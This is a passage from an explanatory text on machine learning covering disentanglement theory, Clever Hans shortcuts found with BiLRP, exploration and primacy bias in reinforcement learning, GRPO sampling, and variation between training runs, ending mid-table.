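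### Can a learner recover the real factors?

Many researchers hoped that models trained without labels would still learn the distinctions people care about. Photographs of a car, for example, can differ in the car's position, its colour and the camera angle. Researchers call a representation disentangled if changing one of these factors changes only one of its numbers. Such a representation would be much easier to explain than that of an ordinary network, whose units mix several factors.

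Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this without assumptions about both the model and the data. The simplest case has two independent factors, say size (z₁) and brightness (z₂), that each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Two mixtures of them are

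a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both mixtures also follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for mixtures of this kind makes them independent. So a and b have the same statistics as size and brightness. A second program could draw pictures from a and b by computing z₁ = (a + b)/√2 and z₂ = (a − b)/√2. It would produce each picture as often as the original program does, but changing a alone would change both size and brightness. A learner that has only the pictures cannot determine which program made them, and a representation that separates one pair of factors mixes the other.

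For independent factors with other distributions, the proof transforms each factor to follow a bell curve, mixes the results as above, and then reverses the transformation. There are infinitely many ways to mix them.

The theorem does not rule out success on real data, which may have structure that suits a particular learner's built-in tendencies, called its inductive biases. Locatello and colleagues therefore also tested six variants of the VAE on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. They trained each variant on each set with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of more than 12,000 models.

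On average, the choice of variant accounted for 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores, and variant and penalty strength together accounted for 59%. The researchers attribute the rest to the random seed. Runs with a poor setting and a lucky seed often scored higher than runs with a good setting and an unlucky seed.

It was also hard to pick out the good models. Measures that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did not reliably track disentanglement. The researchers then used labels to choose a setting and reused it. With the same data and score but a new seed, the reused setting matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the score was different too. All the scores require knowledge of the true factors, which a person with unlabelled data doesn't have. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning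 of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, reports that the scores also sometimes differ in what they count as disentangled.

Most of the images were synthetic. The researchers fixed the six penalty strengths in advance, so a particular variant might do better with more tuning, but that tuning would need labels too. Sparse autoencoders are also trained without labels, and their dictionaries also change with the random seed.

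### Assumptions that pick out one answer

Later work has looked for the weakest assumptions that remove the ambiguity. One approach gives the learner a little information about the data but no labels. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) cites two examples. A learner can recover the factors if the data come in pairs that share some of them, or if it knows when each observation was made and the factors' behaviour changes over time.

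Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, use no such information. They instead assume that the codes form a mixture of bell curves and that the decoder is made of linear pieces, as a ReLU network is. Their weakest result recovers the distribution of the codes up to an affine transformation, so the codes can still mix size and brightness as in the example above. Under stronger assumptions, only the order, scale and zero point of the factors remain undetermined.

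A more ambitious answer comes from Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*. They drop the usual requirement that factors be statistically independent, because distinct properties such as hair length and gender often go together. Instead, they require each factor to change the image in its own direction, at right angles to the changes that the other factors make:

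(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j

Here f is the function that turns factors into images. The paper also requires every combination of factor values to be possible. Its example is a ball on a playing field, whose position could be described by x and y coordinates or by a distance and an angle. On a rectangular field, every x can occur with every y, but the largest distances occur only towards the corners, so x and y are the better description. On the curved end of a running track, the same rule would favour distance and angle.

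This is better read as a candidate for the assumption that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary than as a challenge to the view that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible, which is how Simon and colleagues present it. Their theorem for independent factors also allows at most one factor to follow a bell curve, so it doesn't cover the size and brightness example. They report that networks trained with the right-angle condition reliably recovered the true factors. When the true factors are unknown, however, it is hard to check whether the factors that people care about meet the condition.

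### Explaining why two images are similar

Explaining a classifier starts with a class, such as "tumour". A model trained without labels has no classes, but it still represents some inputs as similar and others as different, so a researcher can ask what in two inputs makes their representations similar.

The usual measure of similarity is the product of the two representations, Φ(x) · Φ(x′), where Φ(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes for x. A method called BiLRP divides this product among pairs of features, one from each input. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from an output and shares each unit's score among the units below it, in proportion to what they contributed. Applied to the kth number in the representation, LRP gives each part i of the image a share Rᵢₖ. BiLRP then multiplies the shares:

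contribution of parts i and j = Σₖ Rᵢₖ R′ⱼₖ

For example, a model might represent each of two X-rays with two numbers. Each X-ray has two parts, a printed annotation and the lungs. The first number is 3 for one X-ray (2 from the annotation, 1 from the lungs) and 2 for the other (all from the annotation). The second number is 1 for both, all from the lungs. The similarity is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, 3·2 + 1·1 = 7.

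| | Annotation of scan 2 | Lungs of scan 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotation of scan 1 | 2·2 = 4 | 0 |
| Lungs of scan 1 | 1·2 = 2 | 1·1 = 1 |

More than half of the similarity comes from the two annotations. For real images, the researchers group pixels into patches, leave out the small contributions and draw the rest as lines between the two pictures.

### X-rays, trucks and fish

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP to check whether unsupervised models judge inputs similar for good reasons. The figures here are from the preprint; *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025. In machine learning, a Clever Hans effect is a correct output that depends on an irrelevant cue. The name comes from a horse called Hans, who seemed to understand human language but was relying on his questioners' facial expressions,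 and failed when he could not see a face (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

Kauffmann and colleagues' medical example uses PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and captions. They combined 2,597 X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays from a GitHub collection, 342 of which showed COVID-19. They trained a simple classifier on PubMedCLIP's representations, and it reached 88.6% accuracy, with both classes weighted equally.

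The classifier got every NIH scan in the test right. On the GitHub scans its accuracy was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the scans from patients who did not have it. That 40% is a rough estimate, since it amounts to ten of only 25 scans, but the explanations from BiLRP support it. They showed that pairs of COVID-19 scans counted as similar largely because of text printed on them. The NIH scans, all of them COVID-negative, usually had markings in the upper right corner, while the COVID-negative GitHub scans had different markings.

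Kauffmann and colleagues also examined CLIP, SimCLR and a related method called Barlow Twins on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They trained classifiers to distinguish eight kinds of truck. CLIP's similarity between two garbage trucks depended partly on a logo in the lower left corner of both photographs. When the researchers added such a logo to every test image, the accuracy of the CLIP-based classifier dropped from 85.0% to 80.5%, and 55.1% of its errors were other trucks mistaken for garbage trucks. The accuracy of the other classifiers hardly changed, and this mistake made up less than 15% of their errors.

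In photographs of 16 kinds of fish, all three unsupervised models responded mainly to the people holding the fish. CLIP relied on faces, while Barlow Twins and SimCLR relied on bodies. The researchers kept only the photographs with people and reweighted the classes, so that the presence of a person no longer indicated the kind of fish. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins, from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR, and from 86.2% to 84.2% for a supervised network.

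In the study's supplement, SimCLR scored 78.4% on photographs without people, almost the same as on those with people, so the presence of people may not explain its drop. Barlow Twins scored 81.1% without people, which does fit that explanation.

### A defect detector that fails on better images

Factories use anomaly detection to find faulty products. Defects are rare and varied, so the detector learns only from images of good products and raises an alarm when a new image differs too much from them. Kauffmann and colleagues studied a simple detector called D2Neighbors, whose anomaly score is roughly the squared distance from a new image to the nearest training images. It did well on five kinds of product (bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood), with an average F1 score of 0.92 out of 1. This score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects the detector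 finds.

To explain an alarm, the researchers first divided the anomaly score among the training images, giving the nearest images the largest shares. They then divided each share among pixels and among spatial frequencies, which separate broad shapes from fine detail. Much of the score came from the defects, but a noticeable part came from fine detail elsewhere, such as specks on a pill or the hairs of a toothbrush.

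The researchers then switched to a better method of shrinking the photographs, which smooths edges. The images became cleaner, but the F1 score fell to 0.80, and the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Fine-grained noise had been adding to the distance between every new image and the training images. Without it, all the anomaly scores fell, and some faulty products no longer reached the alarm threshold. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that compares features from a trained network, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

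Ordinary benchmarks missed these faults because their test data came from the same source as the training data. The test images had the same logos and noise, so a model that relied on them still gave correct answers. An average test score can also hide poor performance on one group, as it did with the GitHub scans. Comparing groups would have revealed that fault, but only to someone who knew where each scan came from. BiLRP can be used without knowing the scans' sources or diagnoses.

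### Is the data or the learner to blame?

A supervised model often learns a false cue because the cue appears with the label in its training data. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that in unsupervised learning the faults come less from the data and more from the learner's inductive biases. CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, and text or a face in the picture often helps identify the right caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins are trained to match different crops of one image, and a person in the centre is likely to appear in both crops. These two models made little use of the logo, which is in a corner.

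CLIP trained on different images from SimCLR and Barlow Twins, so this comparison does not fully separate the effect of the learner from that of the data. The defect detectors are better evidence because the researchers changed only the distance formula, not the images. Squaring the difference at each pixel makes a few large differences, such as those from a crack, count for more than many small ones. After the change of software, the F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.74 with unsquared differences, but only from 0.91 to 0.83 with fourth powers.

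*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) found that every detector it examined relied at least sometimes on irrelevant cues, each in its own way. Combining several detectors reduced the problem, which makes sense if their errors come from different biases.

But whether a cue is irrelevant depends on the task. A logo is a distraction when sorting trucks by type but useful when sorting them by owner. CLIP's training specified neither task, so representing the logo strongly was not an error under its training objective. That representation became a fault when someone built a truck classifier on CLIP.

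### How the fault spreads, and what repairs it

Training a large representation model is expensive, so many developers start from the same one. PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, which calls such shared models a "single point of failure". The piece comes from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work.

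The COVID-19 classifier shows how the inheritance works. Its score for a scan x can be written as

f(x) = θ + Σᵢ αᵢ Φ(x) · Φ(xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are training scans and the classifier learns the numbers αᵢ and θ. Each term is a weighted similarity of the kind that BiLRP explains, so a similarity that comes from printed text goes straight into the diagnosis. In principle, a developer could train the classifier to give the text less weight, but every other developer who uses the model would have to do the same. And a classifier cannot recover details of a fish that the shared model barely represents.

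Kauffmann and colleagues therefore repaired the shared models. In an early layer of CLIP, they removed the channels that responded most strongly to text. For the defect detectors, they blurred all images before training and testing.

| Model | Change to the test | Before | After | After, with repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, trucks | Logo on every image | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, defects | Smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
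| PatchCore, defects | Smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The CLIP result comes from removing five channels. Removing 20 lowered accuracy to 81.2% with or without the logo, so removing too many can make the model worse. The repair would also be harmful in a system that has to read road signs. The researchers report no repair for the X-ray or fish models. All their experiments use images. They expect the approach to extend to language models but have not tested it there.

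### Explanations for maps and clusters

Researchers often inspect a representation by drawing it as a map. t-SNE places inputs with similar representations close together in two dimensions, and the researcher colours the points by a known property. When Kauffmann and colleagues did this for PubMedCLIP, the X-rays clustered more by source than by diagnosis. Such a map can confirm a suspicion, but the researcher has to know which property to colour by. BiLRP can reveal a cue that nobody had thought of, though a person still has to look at the pairs and decide whether the cue is reasonable.

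It is easy to explain exactly why k-means puts a customer in one group rather than the other. The customer is closer to that group's centre, and the difference between the two squared distances splits into a part for each coordinate. In the left and right grouping, the customer at (0,2) has squared distances of 10 and 1 to the two centres, and the difference of 9 comes entirely from how far the customer lives from the shop. In the top and bottom grouping, the squared distances are 6.25 and 2.25, and the difference of 4 comes entirely from the number of children. Both explanations are correct for their own grouping. The owner would need to know which two customers the algorithm started from to find out why it produced one grouping and not the other.

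## How does random exploration shape what a system learns?

In the k-means example, chance affected which two customers the algorithm started from, but the data was the same four customers every time. In reinforcement learning, chance also affects the data. The policy chooses actions, which lead to new situations and rewards. Training on the record of these changes the policy, which then chooses the next actions. If two copies of a walking robot take a few different random steps early on, they will soon be learning from different records.

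In a simple version of the training step, called a policy gradient, the agent plays an episode and then changes its parameters:

θ_new = θ_old + η Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability of taking action aₜ in situation sₜ. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better things went afterwards than expected, so actions with a positive advantage become more likely. The sum covers only the actions the agent took, so an action it never tries adds nothing, however good it would have been.

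### A learner that settles on the worse arm

Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two slot-machine arms. Arm A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.6. Arm B always pays 0.5, so A is the better choice. The learner tries each arm once, then always takes the one with the higher average payout so far, choosing A if they tie.

If the first pull of A fails, A's average is 0 and the learner switches to B. B's average never moves from 0.5, and A's average cannot recover because the learner never pulls A again. The same thing happens later if A's failures ever outnumber its successes. Call the chance of this h. Either the first pull fails, or it succeeds and the failures then have to draw level and afterwards take the lead, each with chance h:

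h = 0.4 + 0.6h²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3 (0.4/0.6). The smaller one applies because A succeeds more often than it fails. Two thirds of runs therefore end on the worse arm, and three in five of those go wrong on the first pull.

Someone reading such a learner's records could correctly conclude that it prefers B because A did badly when the learner tried it. But they could not tell from the records that this preference is a mistake, because the learner stopped collecting the evidence that could have corrected it.

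Continued exploration changes this. The best-known method, epsilon-greedy, picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the current favourite. With K actions, the probabilities are

π(favourite) = 1 − ε + ε/K and π(any other action) = ε/K

With ε = 0.1, a learner that has settled on B still pulls A about once every 20 steps. If A has failed once, a single success raises its average to 0.5, which ties it with B, and the learner breaks the tie in favor of A. Over time, A's average approaches 0.6 and every run comes to prefer A. Because the learner keeps exploring, it still pulls B 5% of the time and earns 0.595 per pull instead of 0.6.

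Engineers therefore often reduce ε during training, for example in a straight line over T steps:

ε(t) = max(ε_min, ε_max − (ε_max − ε_min) · t/T)

If ε falls to zero, the learner makes only a limited number of exploratory pulls, and some runs still end on B. The number of such runs depends partly on the schedule for reducing ε, which the engineer chose before anyone knew what rewards the arms gave.

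### Noise, novelty and entropy

Epsilon-greedy suits a short list of actions. For a robot's joints, which can move by any amount, the usual method is to add noise to the action the network proposes:

a = μ(s) + σξ

Here μ(s) is the proposed action, ξ is a random draw from a bell curve and σ sets the size of the noise. Both methods disturb each action separately, which limits how far the agent gets. An agent that moves at random typically ends up only about √n squares from its starting point after n steps, or ten squares after a hundred steps.

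Mahankali, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared exploration methods in a maze of 50 × 50 squares, with four rooms joined by narrow gaps and no reward anywhere. After 2.5 million steps, an agent that explored only by adding noise to its actions had spent most of its time around the room where it started. Agents using three other methods often reached the other rooms. One of the three, NoisyNet, also uses noise but adds it to the network's weights, so the problem in the maze was more that the action noise changed at every step than that the agent used noise.

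Another of the three methods pays the agent for novelty. The learner trains on an altered reward,

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + bonus(s, a)

where the bonus might be c/√N(s), with N(s) the number of earlier visits to situation s and c a constant. Other bonuses measure how badly a network predicts what the agent sees, on the assumption that predictions are worse in unfamiliar places. Such a bonus can draw an agent through a long stretch without rewards. But Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, point out that novelty is not the same as value, and an agent may pursue new situations that have nothing to do with its task. They also note that almost everything is equally novel at the start of training, so the bonus gives little direction then. Mahankali and colleagues add that neither noise nor bonuses work consistently better across tasks, and that in practice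 people choose between them by trial and error.

An entropy bonus rewards the policy for staying uncertain. Entropy is H(π) = −Σₐ π(a) log π(a), which is 0.69 for two equally likely actions and 0.06 when one of them has a probability of 99%. Training then maximises

E[Σₜ rₜ + β H(π(· | sₜ))]

where β sets the weight of the bonus. Besides producing more varied data, this changes which policy is best. For the two arms, the best policy under the bonus chooses each arm with a probability proportional to exp(average pay/β). With β = 0.1 it pulls A 73% of the time and B 27% of the time, even when its estimates of both arms are perfect. Nothing in the agent's experience explains those pulls of B. They come from the value of β.

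### AlphaZero's noise and its openings

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, adds its noise inside a search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the loop. For each position, the network outputs a probability for every move, p, and an estimate of the game's result, v. A search then runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, favouring moves that look promising or that it has rarely examined. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, and the program draws its move from these. After the game, training reduces

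l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the estimate with the actual result z. The second pulls the network's probabilities towards those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small.

A search guided by p alone might never examine a good move that the network rates as hopeless. In training, AlphaZero therefore adds noise to p in the current position, which is the root of the search:

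P(a) = (1 − w) pₐ + w ηₐ, with η drawn from Dirichlet(α)

The weight w sets the amount of noise. A Dirichlet draw splits a total of 1 at random among the legal moves, and a small α gives most of it to a few moves. Silver and colleagues used an α of 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go, where a typical position has far more legal moves. A move that receives a large share gets more simulations. If they go well, the program plays the move more often and the network learns to propose it, but if they go badly, the search mostly drops it. The simulations thus test a random suggestion before the network learns from it, whereas epsilon-greedy has to take the action to find out what it yields.

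This process does not lead every run to the same style of play. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained the system several times with different seeds and compared its openings. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, Black has two main replies at the third move. One brings out a knight (the Berlin defence) and the other advances the pawn on the left edge of the board. Many players today consider them equally good. After a million training steps, the networks gave Black's replies these probabilities:

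| Black's third move | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight to f6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

These are the network's own probabilities, before any search. In each run, the network strongly favors one of two moves of nearly equal merit, and McGrath and colleagues found many other cases in which preferences differed between runs.

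The preferences also formed early. For the first 25,000 steps, the network treated all opening moves about equally. It then adopted the well-known ones within roughly 30,000 steps. One of the runs that chose the Berlin defence did so at around step 100,000, a tenth of the way through training.

This loop could make a small early difference grow. If one reply comes up slightly more often, the network gets more practice in the positions that follow, plays them better and rates the reply more highly. McGrath and colleagues did not test this mechanism, and their runs also differed in their starting weights, so exploration may not be the only cause. In three runs, however, the values that the network implicitly placed on pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens converged on those in chess textbooks. Chance seems to have the most influence where the options earn nearly the same reward, as with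 the standard replies to the Ruy Lopez, and less where a mistake loses games, as with misjudging the worth of a queen.

### Skills without a task reward

Some agents train with no task reward at all. In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (Achiam, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), an agent receives a random number c at the start of each episode, for example from 1 to 64. It acts for the whole episode, and a second network, the decoder, tries to guess the number from the resulting trajectory τ, the series of situations the agent passed through. Training maximises

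E[log P_D(c | τ)] + β H(π | c)

where P_D is the probability that the decoder gives to the right number. The agent therefore does well if it behaves recognisably differently for each number. The decoder cannot see the actions themselves, since the agent could otherwise signal the number by twitching and ignore its surroundings.

Achiam and colleagues point out that this objective matches that of a variational autoencoder, with the number as the data and the trajectory as the code. Neither objective specifies which code should represent which data, so the number 17 has no meaning before training. If it comes to mean "run backwards", that is probably because the agent's early behaviour under 17 happened to differ in a way the decoder could detect, and training then exaggerated the difference.

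A simulated cheetah learned to run in both directions at many speeds. A simulated hand learned to point, to bring thumb and forefinger together and to make a rude gesture, but it also learned postures that would hurt a person. After 15,000 rounds of training, a simulated toddler with many joints had learned only 40 behaviours, all very unnatural. Achiam and colleagues explain that the movements people find natural are a tiny fraction of all possible movements, and that the objective does not favour them.

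They also tried replacing the decoder with random rewards:

R(s, a, c) = v_c · s

Here s is the list of numbers that describes the agent's situation, and v_c is a random list of weights for behaviour c. Although there were 64 random rewards, the cheetah's behaviours in each run fell into roughly two groups, one that ran forwards at some speed and one that ran backwards at another. This is probably because a random list puts either a positive or a negative weight on forward motion. The random draw then decides the direction for each behaviour, while the cheetah's body and the physics leave few other ways to score well.

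Random rewards worked poorly elsewhere. A simulated swimmer hardly moved, and an ant-like robot behaved inconsistently even when given the same number. Mahankali and colleagues had more success with a similar formula. They computed the reward from features produced by a neural network, drew new weights for every episode and gave the policy those weights. In the four-room maze, their agent's paths spread across all four rooms. Because the studies used different environments and training methods, it is unclear which change made the difference.

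### When early experience counts too much

In the bandit example, an early failure could decide a run because the learner stopped collecting data about A. Agents with neural networks can also fail while still collecting good data, because the network no longer learns from it. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines "primacy bias" as a tendency to overfit early experiences in a way that damages later learning.

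Part of the cause is the replay buffer, a store of past experiences from which many agents draw random batches for training. Early records are in the store longer, so the agent uses them more often. If it makes one update per step from 256 random records, it uses the record from step i about 256 · ln(T/i) times by step T. In a run of a million steps, it uses the record from step 1,000 about 1,770 times and the one from step 500,000 about 177 times.

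In an extreme first test, Nikishin and colleagues let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on those points, and then resumed normal training. After almost a million new data points, the robot had still not recovered.

No practical system would train like that, so their second experiment is more informative. An agent that made nine updates per step, instead of the usual one, performed poorly on the same task. The researchers then gave its stored experience to a new agent with random weights. The new agent improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance, so the failing agent had collected adequate data but could not learn from it. An investigator who had only the stored data could not tell that they came from a failed run.

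As a remedy, Nikishin and colleagues propose periodically resetting the last few layers to new random weights, or the whole network if it is small, while keeping the stored experience. On 26 Atari games, this raised one method's average score from 0.38 to 0.48. On simulated control tasks, it raised the scores of two other methods from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762, though the uncertainty ranges for 501 and 656 overlap. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, as one would expect if overuse of early data was the problem. They brought no major benefit on some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run.

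Later research treats primacy bias as part of a wider problem called plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists three mechanisms that need not occur together: units that stop responding, weights that keep growing, and representations that collapse into fewer dimensions. According to *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025), resets do not fully solve the problem, because older records still dominate the batches after each reset.

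*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that plasticity loss is strongest very early in training and that noisy observations make it worse. It also reports that plasticity loss and overfitting to early samples tend to cause only gradual declines, while sudden collapses come from runaway errors in the agent's estimates of future reward. Some of the dramatic failures in the 2022 experiments may therefore have had more than one cause. Nikishin and colleagues themselves describe runs in which the agent's reward estimates diverged and a reset gave it another chance to learn.

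Primacy bias also occurs without exploration. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) finds it in models of up to about a billion parameters that learn from one kind of data after another, and larger models are less affected. In reinforcement learning the damage can compound, because an agent that has learned badly also collects worse data.

### Sampling several answers from a language model

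When a language model trains by reinforcement learning, the model is the policy and each token it writes is an action. It explores mainly by sampling. The probability of each token is proportional to exp(score/temperature), so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. With only two tokens to choose from, a token with a 1% probability at temperature 1 has a probability of about 4.5% at temperature 1.5.

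Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each one. For a mathematics problem, the reward might be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

| Rewards in the group | Advantages | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | The first response becomes more likely, the others less |
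| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No update |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No update |

In the last two rows the standard deviation is zero, and implementations set the advantages to zero. A model therefore learns nothing from the problem if it always fails or always succeeds.

A behaviour with a 1% chance per response appears in 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%, of groups of 16 responses. At 0.01%, it appears in about one group in 600. Luck therefore partly determines which rare behaviours are trained at all, especially early on. When one does succeed, the effect is strong, because a single correct answer in a group of 16 has an advantage of √15, or about 3.9, compared with 1.73 in a group of four.

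The basic method gives every token of a response the same advantage. If the only correct response in a group opens with a joke, the update makes the joke more likely along with the reasoning. This effect averages out over many groups if jokes are unrelated to success, but when successes are rare, there are few to average over.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or select among them?

GRPO learns only from responses that the model already produces, so some researchers argue that it cannot teach a model anything really new. The dispute is mostly about training in which a program checks the answers and rewards correct ones, for example in mathematics. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) sets out both positions.

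The usual evidence is a measure called pass@k, the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. Its average pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@128 is almost 100%. Training might raise its success rate to 90% on the first problem and reduce it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 would then rise to 45%, but pass@128 would fall to 50% because the model no longer solves the second problem.

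Some researchers cite results of this kind to argue that reinforcement learning only selects among solutions that the base model (the model before this training) could already reach with enough attempts, making the model quicker to find them. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) adds a theoretical argument that such training is unlikely to get past the base model's limits. But *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) found that long training let a model solve a wider range of problems on artificial reasoning tasks, and *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reported new strategies on extremely hard tasks.

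Nguyen and colleagues argue that primacy bias can explain both sets of results, treating the base model's original training as the early experience. They began with a small network that classified handwritten digits. When its first round of training had included some digits far more often than others, reinforcement learning on easy or evenly mixed digits reduced its pass@k. Training on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. A network that started from random weights did not lose coverage.

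They then trained a three-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems sorted by how often the model solved them. The table gives pass@128 on three sets of test problems after 512 training steps.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
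| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on everything or on easy problems lowered all three scores, which supports the selection view. The evidence for expansion is weaker. Training on hard problems raised only two of the scores, and the gain on MATH-500 was about one problem in 500. When the researchers extended this training to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell, but it rose steadily on problems that the base model had never solved. They conclude that the model was learning to solve new problems while forgetting how to solve old ones, so the result depends on how many easy problems the test contains.

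Whether those newly solved problems count as a new ability depends on what "never solved" means. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has an 88% chance of failing 128 times in a row. A language model gives a nonzero probability to every possible text, so in the strictest sense any correct solution was already there to select.

Selection can also build on itself. Suppose a hard problem requires two tricks, and the model uses each in 1% of responses, independently of the other. Both appear together in only one of 10,000 responses, too rarely for training to make much use of them. If training on easier problems first raises each trick to 50%, both appear together in 25% of responses, and at least once in 99% of groups of 16 responses. AlphaZero is the extreme case. Its untrained network gave some probability to every legal move, but training clearly did more than select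 a chess ability the network already had. However, AlphaZero also had a search that found better moves than the network proposed, and it played 44 million games of chess.

The selection view is therefore more plausible as a claim about typical training runs than as a limit on the method. Nguyen and colleagues offer some support for this narrower claim. They approximated several publicly available models by multiplying the base model's slopes at the start of training by the total change in the parameters. This closely reproduced the outputs of the four models trained by reinforcement learning, but not those of two trained on worked examples. The models came from different developers and were trained on different data, so this is not a controlled comparison. If the result holds up, the base model's training data will explain much of what these reasoning models do, and the responses sampled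 during reinforcement learning will mainly explain why some of the base model's habits became more common than others.

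## Would the same training produce the same system twice?

If an engineer trains a network and then runs the same program again on the same data, the second network will usually have different weights. Much of the difference comes from random choices that a seed can make repeatable, but some comes from the hardware, which the seed doesn't control.

*Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) lists five common sources of difference between training runs in reinforcement learning: the starting weights, the random choice of training batches, the exploratory actions, chance events in the environment, and arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs). A model that learns from a fixed data set has no exploration or environment, but the other three sources remain.

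GPU arithmetic can make repeated training runs differ. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, and the order in which it adds their results can vary. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs typically keep about seven digits in training, or fewer to save time, so the differences are much smaller.

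### When small differences grow

In the earlier example of gradient descent with one parameter, each step replaces w with 0.6w + 1.2. If one run starts at w = 1 and another at w = 2, the gap between them shrinks by 40% at every step, and both approach 3, the only value that fits the data.

The gap between two runs can also grow during training. Suppose a model multiplies its input by w², the input is 1 and the target is 4. The loss is (w² − 4)², and its slope near w = 0 is about −16w. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step there multiplies w by about 1.16. Two runs that start at 0.001 and −0.001 end at 2 and −2.

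Two models can have different weights but give identical outputs. For example, a model that uses only the square of its weight gives the same output whether that weight is 2 or −2. In large networks, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, also changes the list of weights but not the behaviour. Researchers who want to know whether two runs produced different systems therefore have to compare what the systems do.

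In reinforcement learning, differences between training runs also grow through the data each agent collects. Nagarajan and colleagues call this the cascading effect. Even a rounding error can start it by changing which of two almost equally rated actions an agent takes.

### One source of randomness at a time

Nagarajan and colleagues measured each source of randomness separately by training agents to play Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against rows of bricks. The agents used deep Q-learning, which estimates the future score from each action and normally picks the action with the highest estimate. The researchers gave every random process its own seed and used a setting that makes GPU arithmetic repeatable. With everything fixed, five runs produced identical results. They then did five runs for each source, letting only that source vary.

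Each run lasted 20 million steps. In the final test, every agent played 100 different games and always took its highest-ranked action. Agents in the same group played the same games, so any difference in their scores came from their networks. The standard deviation measures how far the five scores typically were from their average.

| What varied | Average final score | Standard deviation | As a share of the average |
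| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 | 0% |
| Choice of batches | 132.8 | 8.9 | 6.7% |
| GPU arithmetic | 126.5 | 15.7 | 12.4% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 21.4 | 16.9% |
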